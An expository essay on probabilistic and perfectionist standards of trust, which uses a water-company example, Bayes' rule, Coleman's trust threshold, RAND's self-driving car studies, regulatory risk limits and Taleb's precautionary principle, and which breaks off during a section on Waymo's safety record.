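# Probabilistic and perfectionist standards for trusting institutions and technologies

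## What trust is, and two standards for giving it

People depend every day on institutions and technologies they cannot inspect, such as water companies, airlines, hospitals, banks and software. To judge whether this dependence is sensible, they need a standard. A person using a perfectionist standard withholds trust unless something rules out failure or betrayal. Under a probabilistic standard, a person decides how much to trust by weighing the estimated chance of good performance against what is at stake.

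Someone about to drink a glass of tap water has probably never tested it, has never met the staff of the treatment works, and doesn't know when an inspector last visited. A strict perfectionist would not drink it, because nothing they know rules out a broken filter, a contaminated main or a falsified reading. Someone using the probabilistic standard would consider how often such water makes people ill, how bad an illness would be, what the company stands to lose if its water causes one, who checks the supply, and what else there is to drink. By that standard, the same person would drink the water in a town with a sound supply but might refuse it in a town with a burst sewer. Perfectionism seems eccentric when applied to water, but much less so when applied to a nuclear reactor, where one failure can do irreversible harm.

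In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), drawn from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that people who say they mistrust big companies mostly keep drinking the water those companies supply, though anyone who seriously doubted it could boil it or buy bottled water. She took this as a sign that they still trust. But she added that when people have no choice, their actions are equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust.

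### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Drinking the water is at least reliance, which means acting on the supposition that someone or something will perform, for whatever reason. Reliance does not require certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports Richard Holton's view that to rely on something happening, a person need only plan on it and work around the supposition that it will happen. One can rely on a chair, the weather or a rival's greed.

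Trust is a narrower kind of reliance, in which someone relies on an agent for a particular matter and the agent could betray them or let them down, not merely disappoint them. It usually has three parts: A trusts B to do X. O'Neill might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and her bank with a current account but not with her life savings. Pollsters who ask whether people trust doctors leave out the X, so respondents have to average over distinct judgements. Some philosophers think a simpler, two-part trust comes first, in which A just trusts B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Paul Faulkner's example of an infant who trusts its mother with no task in mind. The three-part form is the useful one for water companies and aircraft, because without an X we can't say what would count as failure.

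B is trustworthy if B is competent and willing to do what A trusts B to do, whether or not A actually trusts B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is trustworthy. Suppose a drinker made sensible enquiries but fell ill because the company had been secretly cutting corners. The drinker's trust was justified but not well-grounded, so the illness alone does not show that the drinker judged badly.

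### Why a guarantee cannot come first

O'Neill's argument about guarantees starts from the elaborate things societies do to make trust safe. Contracts spell out undertakings, professional codes define duties, auditors go through accounts, examiners mark candidates, and police investigate crimes. Each arrangement works only if the people who run it do their job, and O'Neill asks in brackets whether the auditors, examiners and police are trustworthy. A government can appoint someone to audit the auditors, but the same question applies to that person. The chain of checks either goes on forever or stops at someone nobody has checked. Someone who had proof would not need to trust, and O'Neill concludes that people need trust precisely because all guarantees are incomplete.

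Suppose the drinker insists on a laboratory certificate. The certificate is only as reliable as the laboratory is competent and honest, and to check that, the drinker must rely on an accrediting body, whose staff are also strangers. A drinker who switches to bottled water relies on the bottler, and one who boils the water relies on whoever said that boiling works against this particular contaminant. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) describes a basic trust in our own senses, in objects and in one another that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. If she is right, even a chemist who tests the water at home relies on trust.

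So a person who demands a guarantee before trusting anyone can either never trust, which would mean giving up almost everything that other people control, or accept some guarantor without a guarantee. In the second case, they have only moved their trust from the company to the laboratory. That may well be an improvement, since a laboratory with no stake in the result is probably more trustworthy than a company that tests its own product. But making that judgment requires comparing odds, which the demand for a guarantee was supposed to replace.

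O'Neill's regress argument shows that nobody can have a complete guarantee, but it leaves open how much assurance is enough. A person can accept every step of it and still refuse to fly with an airline whose safety is merely fair. O'Neill wants people to trace claims to sources they can check, and to extend or reduce their trust as they watch performance. She also describes the harm done by chasing perfect control. Record-keeping, she says, takes up time that doctors have for patients, and the procedures for preparing police cases are so demanding that fewer criminals reach court. These are observations from a lecture, without measurements to support them, but they illustrate how a safeguard can damage the performance it is meant to protect.

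The word "guarantee" also covers several different demands, and it is easy to confuse them. The strictest is for proof that failure is impossible. Mathematicians have proofs of that kind, but an engineer can prove something only about a description of a waterworks, and somebody must then vouch that the pipes match the description.

A spotless record is a more practical requirement, since companies can have one, but it only covers the past. A company in its first week has a spotless record, and so does one that hides its lapses. O'Neill remarks that nobody knows how much untrustworthy conduct goes undetected.

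Other people want to be certain that B's motives are good, but good motives do not secure good results. In her lectures *Trust*, Annette Baier (1991) retells a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool, promises to catch him, and misses. The father meant well throughout, but his incompetence put the boy under water. The boy goes on trusting him, which Baier finds less strange than it looks, because incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will.

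### Is trust only an estimate?

The political theorist Russell Hardin offers one philosophical version of the probabilistic standard. In a passage from his 2002 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says rational trust begins with a rough estimate of whether the other party will prove trustworthy under certain conditions, which the truster corrects as new evidence arrives. The evidence may come from past dealings or from knowledge of the social pressures that will keep the other party trustworthy. Hardin's own theory of trustworthiness, "encapsulated interest", is that trustworthy people have their own reasons to look after the truster's interests. Each person makes their own estimate. In an earlier article, *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992), Hardin insisted that people must choose with the knowledge they have, and that bad early experience may leave someone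 less trusting and so with fewer chances of mutual gain. On this view, two newcomers to a town could form different estimates of the same water company without either being irrational.

Baier and the philosopher Karen Jones object that all this describes reliance and leaves trust out. Baier's best-known example, from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. In Baier's view, they predicted his behaviour accurately but did not trust him, because they were not relying on his good will towards them. Similarly, after someone has poisoned food in a shop, shoppers may keep buying there because they expect new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They no longer trust their fellow customers, but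 rely on their fear of the guards. Jones calls accounts like Hardin's "risk-assessment views" and complains that they do not distinguish trust from reliance.

Another worry about updating is that gathering evidence may be incompatible with trust. Someone who secretly follows a friend's car to make sure the friend drives straight home has arguably stopped trusting the friend. Yet some precautions seem harmless. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance without withdrawing any trust. Checking can spoil a friendship, but it is hard to see how reading a water company's inspection reports would harm a customer's relationship with the company.

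Baier emphasizes motives, but she is not a perfectionist about them. She defines trust as accepting vulnerability to ill will that is possible but not expected, and she asks for good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds to expect ill will. This standard is not perfectionist because good grounds come in degrees. Baier disagrees with Hardin about what the truster estimates and whether trusting is only a matter of estimating.

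Katherine Hawley's commitment account draws on both sides. On this account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. To distrust her is to hold the same belief but not rely on her. Hawley's example is a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch and lets someone else eat the leftovers. The person who eats them relies on the colleague but has no complaint if one day nothing is left. If the two had planned to eat together, the colleague would owe an apology. Someone who acts in line with a commitment is trustworthy in that respect, whether she acts from kindness or from fear of being fired. Hawley can therefore explain betrayal, as Baier wanted, without appealing to motives.

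The account has counterexamples. In one, from Andrew Kirton, a sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and felt betrayed when they kept to it. It seems that people can trust others to break a commitment. Another criticism, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, matters more for the choice between standards. When a commitment is implicit or unwelcome, its existence gives the truster little evidence of what the other party will do. A commitment determines what A may hold B to, but A still has to estimate how likely B is to deliver.

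Much of this dispute is less pressing when B is an institution. Jones allows that firms and government bodies have wills in a broad sense, so on her view people can trust them. Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), doubted that the distinction between trustworthy and merely reliable has the same significance for groups as for individuals, and other philosophers have since defended group trust against her. Institutions' commitments, however, are easy to find in licences, contracts, published standards and manifestos. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) argues that a conception of trust based on commitments serves political purposes better than one based on moral motives or on responsiveness to being trusted. For example, a customer made ill by tap water needs to know what the water company undertook to do before deciding whether to be angry with it.

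The distinction is sharper with machines. A shelf that collapses under a vase hasn't betrayed anyone. Jones holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", which could include a machine that is itself an agent. Judging an ordinary machine involves both the chance that it works and the conduct of those who built it and vouched for it, but trust in the strict sense concerns only those people. Motives are still relevant to both standards as evidence. For example, shoppers who rely on fear of the guards need to know when the guards go home, because people may behave differently after that.

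### Credence and Bayes' rule

Hardin's "updating" has an exact form in probability theory. A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 for certainly false and 1 for certainly true. Bayes' rule gives the credence that a person should have in a claim H after learning some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall. Writing the same formula for "not H" and dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves a version that is easier to use:

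new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the credence that the claim H is true divided by the credence that it is false. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), measures how much more probable the evidence E is if H is true than if it is false.

As an invented example, suppose a newcomer to a town has a credence of 0.8 that the water company is careful and 0.2 that it is careless, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that it is careful. A careful company passes a surprise inspection with probability 0.9, and a careless company passes with probability 0.3. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7.

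| What the newcomer learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds, careful to careless | Credence that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| The company announces that it is careful, as either kind would | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| One pass | 3 | 12 to 1 | 0.92 |
| Three passes | 27 | 108 to 1 | 0.99 |
| Three passes and one failure | 27/7 | 108 to 7 | 0.94 |
| One failure only | 1/7 | 4 to 7 | 0.36 |

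Someone who demands a spotless record would reject the company with three passes and a failure, although the newcomer has more reason to think it careful than after a single pass. If careless companies sometimes pass, no run of passes can raise the credence to 1, and only evidence that a careless company could never produce would do so. The multiplication also assumes that each inspection is an independent test. If the company has bribed the one inspector who makes all the visits, three passes are no stronger evidence than one.

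A careful company can still fail. Suppose a careful company has a 0.99 probability of getting through a year without contamination, and a careless one has a probability of 0.80. Before any inspection, the newcomer's estimate of a clean year is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.952. If the company passes one inspection, the estimate rises to about 0.975, which roughly halves the estimated risk, from 4.8 to 2.5 per cent. Even if the newcomer were certain that the company was careful, the estimate would only be 0.99.

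The newcomer learns from inspections, which check the facts, but often no such check is available. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish models in which people update their trust in a source based on outcomes from models in which they update it based on their own beliefs, trusting the source more when it agrees with what they already think. In the second kind of model, a person who starts out wrong will lose trust in sources that are right. At the extreme, someone who begins with a credence of 0 that the company is careful will stay at 0 whatever the inspectors find, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

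The newcomer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to change their confidence that the water is safe, but not to decide how confident they must be before drinking it. Whether 0.975 is high enough depends on how ill the water could make someone and what else there is to drink.

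## Choosing the comparison and deciding how sure to be

The newcomer first has to decide what they would drink instead of tap water, since bottled water and an untested well are very different alternatives. They can then work out how likely the tap water must be to stay clean for it to be the better choice.

### Naming the real alternative

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised other economists for taking what he called the "nirvana approach", in which they judged an existing institution inefficient because it fell short of an ideal one. He thought they were wrong to treat the ideal as one of the options, and wanted them to compare real institutions with one another. In a passage reproduced on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he accepted that economists could use an ideal as a yardstick, measuring every practical option against it and picking the one that came closest.

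Demsetz was criticizing a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, which argued that private firms invest too little in invention and that the government, or some other body not run for profit, therefore needed to finance research. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, goes through the three fallacies Demsetz named in his reply.

He called the first "the grass is always greener". Arrow had examined the market's faults and, largely on that basis, recommended the government instead. Arrow discussed some problems with government finance at the end of his paper, but they did not change his verdict on the market.

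The "free lunch" fallacy concerned risk. Arrow pointed out that inventors could not fully pass their risks to other people because the economy lacked many of the contracts they would need. Demsetz answered that such contracts cost money to arrange. If they cost more than they are worth, doing without them wastes nothing, just as a mining company wastes nothing by leaving ore that is too expensive to dig up.

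Arrow also observed that insurance is incomplete because insured people take less care. Demsetz replied that anyone who counts this against the market is assuming that "people could be different". He added that government employees dislike risk too, and that politicians put off improving the postal service for fear of losing votes over job cuts.

A customer can make the same mistakes about a water company. They might reject it for missing a contaminated batch without asking how often bottlers miss one, or demand hourly tests at every tap without considering how much the tests would add to their own bill. They might also require that its employees never cut corners when unsupervised, a standard no supplier meets.

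However, Demsetz's argument is easy to abuse. He supposed, without giving figures, that the missing contracts would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute goes further and calls their absence a market success, which does not follow unless someone has checked the costs. A water company that answers every complaint by saying that nothing is perfect has not made a comparison either, and it may be much worse than an imperfect rival.

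### An example: when to allow self-driving cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, published a comparison of the kind Demsetz wanted. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, considered when the United States should let consumers use automated vehicles. One policy would allow the vehicles once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, while stricter policies would wait until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. People would keep driving themselves in the meantime, and more than 37,000 people had died on American roads in 2016.

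The model behind the report calculates how many people would die each year with and without automated vehicles, but it does not forecast how the technology will develop. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user supplies the main assumptions: how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, when and how widely automated vehicles will spread, how safe they will be at first, how quickly they will improve, and whether owners can upgrade them.

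Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios for the introduction of autonomous vehicles. Introducing them earlier saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year consumers can buy the cars | 2020 | 2040 |
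| Safety at introduction | 10 per cent better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they cover 80 per cent of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario the cars are about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, and the 1.1 million figure depends far more on that improvement than on the initial 10 per cent. If every car in America had instead become automated overnight, 10 per cent safer than a human driver, and had never improved, that would save about 3,700 lives a year, or 185,000 over fifty years, with deaths otherwise staying at the 2016 level.

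Kalra and Groves assumed that cars learn from driving, so a large fleet improves faster than a small one. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect in simulators and small trials, waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths. In the cases most favourable to waiting that they tried, it led to about as many deaths as early introduction, but they thought it implausible that the cars would improve so quickly without wide use. Their reasoning is sensible, but it is an assumption about machine learning, not a result of the model. The early scenario also did not happen, since no manufacturer was selling consumers a fully driverless car in 2020.

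RAND's Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry and so lead to more deaths than anything else. She said the right standard probably lies somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The full report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), also favours a "middle ground". There was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached any of these standards, partly because, as earlier RAND work had found, test driving alone could take decades to prove it. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the report.

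Whether an automated car is "safer than a human driver" depends on which drivers, cars and conditions it is compared with. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a new car with the latest safety equipment driving on empty streets in good weather. Its developer compares it with the average American driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow or while drunk. The new car would look safer even if its software drove badly. Road type alone can outweigh a 10 per cent difference in safety. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

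They also describe a "risk subsidy." Suppose a manufacturer fits automatic emergency braking to all its cars, then adds software that takes over the driving. The cars crash less than the national average, but only because of the brakes, and each would be safer still if its owner drove it. A buyer choosing between old and new cars should compare the new car with the national fleet. An owner deciding whether to switch on the software should compare it with driving the same car by hand. The software could pass the first comparison and fail the second, so accurate figures can still lead to the wrong decision if they are used to make the wrong comparison.

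### The trust threshold

Once the alternative is settled, simple arithmetic can show how likely good performance must be for trusting to be the better choice. The sociologist James Coleman did this calculation by treating trust as a bet. His main example is a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, who got a call one Friday afternoon from a Norwegian shipowner. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release the man's ship until it was paid £200,000. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract, because he believed the shipowner was honest and able to repay.

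Let G be what the truster gains, compared with the alternative, if the other party performs, and let L be what the truster loses, again compared with the alternative, if it does not. If the probability of good performance is p, the expected benefit of trusting is

pG − (1 − p)L

Trusting pays when this is greater than zero. Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, writes the condition in terms of odds: p / (1 − p) must be greater than L / G. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

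p > L / (L + G)

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the truster only needs p to be above one half. If the loss is 99 times the gain, p must be above 0.99. The Hambros manager stood to lose £200,000 and to gain the shipowner's future business. If he valued that business at £2,000, he needed to be just over 99 per cent sure of repayment. Most of us would not be that sure about a stranger on the telephone, but his job was to know about Norwegian shipowners. Coleman notes that people look for information to move p well above or below the threshold, so that they can be confident of the decision.

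Suppose the newcomer to the town can buy safe bottled water for £200 a year. Suppose also that drinking contaminated tap water for a year would make them ill, and that they would pay £5,000 to avoid the illness. If the tap water is clean, drinking it saves them £200. If it is contaminated, the illness outweighs that saving by £4,800. Drinking tap water is therefore the better choice only if the probability that it is clean is above a threshold of 4,800 / 5,000, or 0.96.

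Before any inspection, the newcomer put the chance of a clean year at 0.952. A single passed inspection raised it to about 0.975. So they should buy bottles before the inspection and drink from the tap after it. A different alternative would give a different threshold:

| Safe alternative to the tap | G | L | Threshold | At 0.952 | At 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water carried from another town, at £500 a year in time and effort | £500 | £4,500 | 0.90 | Drink | Drink |
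| Bottled water at £200 a year | £200 | £4,800 | 0.96 | Refuse | Drink |
| Bottled water at £100 a year | £100 | £4,900 | 0.98 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Free bottled water | £0 | £5,000 | 1 | Refuse | Refuse |

All of these alternatives are perfectly safe, but real ones seldom are, and even a small risk that is easy to overlook can reverse the decision. If the £200 bottles carried a 1 per cent chance of the same illness, that risk would add £50 to their expected cost and lower the threshold to 0.95. The newcomer should then drink the tap water even before the inspection.

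The threshold reaches 1 only if G is zero or if L is unlimited compared with G. So, leaving aside the psychological appeal of zero risk, a person who demands certainty is assuming that refusing loses them nothing or that the possible loss is unlimited. Someone who can buy mushrooms in a shop does lose almost nothing by refusing a wild one that is 99 per cent likely to be harmless. But they could not refuse an operation on those grounds if their illness would otherwise kill them.

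Coleman's formula is for a truster who neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, so a cautious person using it must count a large loss as more than its cash value. It also covers only one decision with two outcomes, whereas in practice people can often start with a small amount of trust and learn from the result. A bank can lend £2,000 before it lends £200,000, and what it learns from the small loan is part of the gain. Similarly, early introduction does well in RAND's model because putting the first cars on the road makes the later ones safer.

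### How regulators have set the level

Regulators make this decision for millions of people at once. In 1958 the United States Congress came close to a pure perfectionist standard when it passed the Delaney Clause as part of a law on food additives. Under the clause, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, whatever its dose or benefit.

The clause did not let officials make comparisons. In 1977, after studies found bladder tumours in rats fed large amounts of saccharin, the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban it, although it was then the main artificial sweetener available to diabetics. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label, which it dropped in 2000 after scientists concluded that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in humans. The agency also tried to approve a cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, which it estimated would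 cause cancer in at most one in 19 billion users over a lifetime. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that a parallel clause for colour additives made no exception for trivial risks.

The clause caused a worse problem with pesticides. In the same year the National Research Council pointed out that it could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using older and more dangerous ones. The Council called this the Delaney paradox. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and required instead a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The clause still applies to additives and colourings. The Food and Drug Administration relied on it in January 2025 to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3, which causes tumours in male rats, although the agency said that the mechanism behind those tumours does not occur in humans.

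The Supreme Court considered a similar question in 1980, in a case about benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 without estimating how many lives this would save. Its policy was that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so employers should reduce exposure as far as was feasible. The court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, since few people call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. The agency first had to show that the risk was significant. As a rough guide, he wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance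 of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. In 1987 the agency estimated the risk and adopted the limit of 1 part per million again. Requiring estimates therefore delayed the stricter limit by several years but did not necessarily weaken protection.

Aviation regulators based their very strict standard on what aircraft had already achieved. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as no more than about one in a billion for each hour of flight. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in every ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the one-in-ten-million rate equally between them, so the one-in-a-billion target applies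 to each type of failure and not to the aircraft as a whole. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, should be able to cause a catastrophe, because estimates of such small probabilities may be wrong.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from risks that people already face. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living near a plant, with a matching goal for cancer. To give engineers a more usable target, its staff also aim for damage to a reactor's core to happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

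Britain relies mainly on a rule with no fixed number, which requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The courts explained the phrase in 1949, after an unsupported roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a miner. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, also generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It regards a yearly risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable.

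Under the ALARP standard ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an employer doesn't have to remove all risk, but it must justify each risk it leaves. It can't do that just by saying that nothing is perfect. A factory with a good safety record still breaks the law if it has failed to install a cheap guard on a dangerous machine.

### Risks of ruin

Apart from Congress in the Delaney Clause, none of these regulators treated a loss as too terrible to weigh against benefits. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by the former trader and writer on risk Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors, argues that some losses are. It distinguishes ordinary harm from ruin, a loss that nobody can recover from. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses everything has nothing left to bet. At the scale of the planet, ruin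 would be human extinction or the end of life. When an action is suspected of carrying such a risk, the paper requires its proponents to show with near-certainty that it is safe, and does not accept ordinary benefits as compensation.

Their main argument is that small chances accumulate. If each exposure carries a probability r of ruin, the chance of being ruined at some point in n exposures is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

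If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, a single exposure looks reasonable. After 10,000 exposures the chance of ruin is 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent. Someone who accepts the first risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next, and so will keep going until they are ruined.

They also argue that ruin lasts forever, so the loss is infinite and remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. In the threshold formula, L becomes infinite and the threshold goes to 1. Evidence also helps little, because nobody can observe an extinction and then correct the policy, and we would see a long record without disaster right up until one happened.

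Taleb and his co-authors apply this standard narrowly. They leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the damage from an accident is local and fairly well understood. Adding up the risk across many reactors does not by itself change that. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors damaged its core once in 10,000 years, there would be an accident somewhere about every 25 years, which would be terrible, but people could survive it and learn from it. They treat genetically modified crops differently because the plants can spread and interbreed with wild ones, and nobody could recall them. That is a claim about biology, so a reader can accept the argument about ruin and still doubt that these crops could cause it.

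The accumulation argument is strong, but it holds only if the risk stays roughly the same with each exposure. If the first exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin and people learn enough to halve the chance each time, the total chance stays below one in 5,000 however long they continue. But it is hard to establish whether people are learning to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

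The argument from infinite harm is weaker. Almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a global catastrophe, and so does doing nothing. If that harm is infinite, the expected harm is infinite either way, and we can't compare the two. Taleb and his co-authors reply that some risks are practically zero, since the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But deciding which small probabilities to round down to zero still requires a judgement about odds.

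A standard can be very strict without assuming an infinite loss. If the loss is a billion times the gain, the threshold is 0.999999999. The probabilistic standard can therefore be almost as demanding as the perfectionist one when the stakes are high enough, and it still lets the truster weigh the risks of refusing.

Refusing a technology can also carry a risk of ruin. Suppose a new technology has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe but would prevent a different one that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. People who refuse it because it might cause ruin are choosing roughly ten times the chance of ruin. A vaccine against a lethal pandemic or a system for deflecting asteroids could present this kind of choice, and energy may already present it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* treats uncertainty about climate models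 as a reason for more caution about the climate, but it also applies the principle to large-scale nuclear power. If burning fossil fuels and replacing them with thousands of reactors both threaten ruin, people cannot use a rule against ruin to choose between them and have to estimate which is more likely to cause it.

Taleb and his co-authors reject one version of this reply. They call it deceitful to defend genetically modified crops with the threat of famine, and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Hunger, they say, comes mostly from bad economic and agricultural policy, and the United States could feed many more people if it stopped making fuel from more than 40 per cent of its maize. This is a good answer if governments will change those policies. If they won't, Taleb and his co-authors are comparing the crops with an alternative that isn't available,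 which is the mistake Demsetz described. Either way, they defend rejecting the crops by comparing them with an alternative.

### When one person gains and another bears the loss

The threshold formula assumes that the person who gains from trusting is also the one harmed if that trust is misplaced. This is true of the newcomer, who both drinks the water and saves the £200. But the passenger in a self-driving car gains free time while a pedestrian may bear much of the risk. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians would have good reason to object to it.

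One response is to work out a separate threshold for each group. A pedestrian's alternative to automated cars is human drivers, so the pedestrian also gains if automated cars are less likely to hit them. If the cars are more likely to hit them and they get nothing in return, no overall safety figure should persuade them. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may look like a perfectionist about its safety, but they may have judged correctly how little the plant offers them. The Health and Safety Executive's limits reflect a similar distinction, since it tolerates more risk for workers, who are paid and have some choice about the job, than for the public.

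A European Commission expert report in 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than before, even if total harm falls. That rule, applied strictly, would forbid the car that saves 900 lives. Koopman and Widen accept that limiting transfers of risk from one group to another may reduce the overall benefit, but they argue for limits largely because the public is unlikely to accept the alternative. They mostly leave open the moral question of whether such transfers are also unfair.

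The people who lose and the people who gain can also live at different times. In RAND's early scenario, most of the 1.1 million people are saved decades after the cars go on sale, by vehicles that have learned from the crashes of earlier ones. Because the first cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they do not put today's road users as a whole at greater risk. If a company released cars that were more dangerous than human drivers so that they would learn faster, more of today's road users would die for the sake of a benefit that might never arrive.

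## Reading a track record

Suppose the newcomer learns that the water company has gone 25 years without contaminating the supply. The newcomer needs to be more than 96 per cent sure of a clean year before choosing the tap over £200 of bottled water. The record alone does not establish this, because a company that contaminated its water one year in ten, on average, would still have a 7 per cent chance of going 25 years without an incident.

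### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that every trial carries the same chance p of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

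Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. On its record of 25 clean years alone, the water company's bound is 3/25, or 12 per cent a year (11.3 per cent without the approximation). The company would need about 75 clean years to bring the bound down to the newcomer's 4 per cent.

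The bound means that if the true rate were above 12 per cent, a record this clean would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below 12 per cent. To work out that probability, the newcomer also needs a starting opinion about the company, as Bayes' rule requires.

*Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND, 2016) uses the same reasoning to calculate how many miles of driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to cover without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported for every 100 million miles,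 so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to keep driving until about 96 people had been killed to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

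### Waymo's first 271 million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's minimum. It reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By its own analysis, its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. Those figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo had 3.

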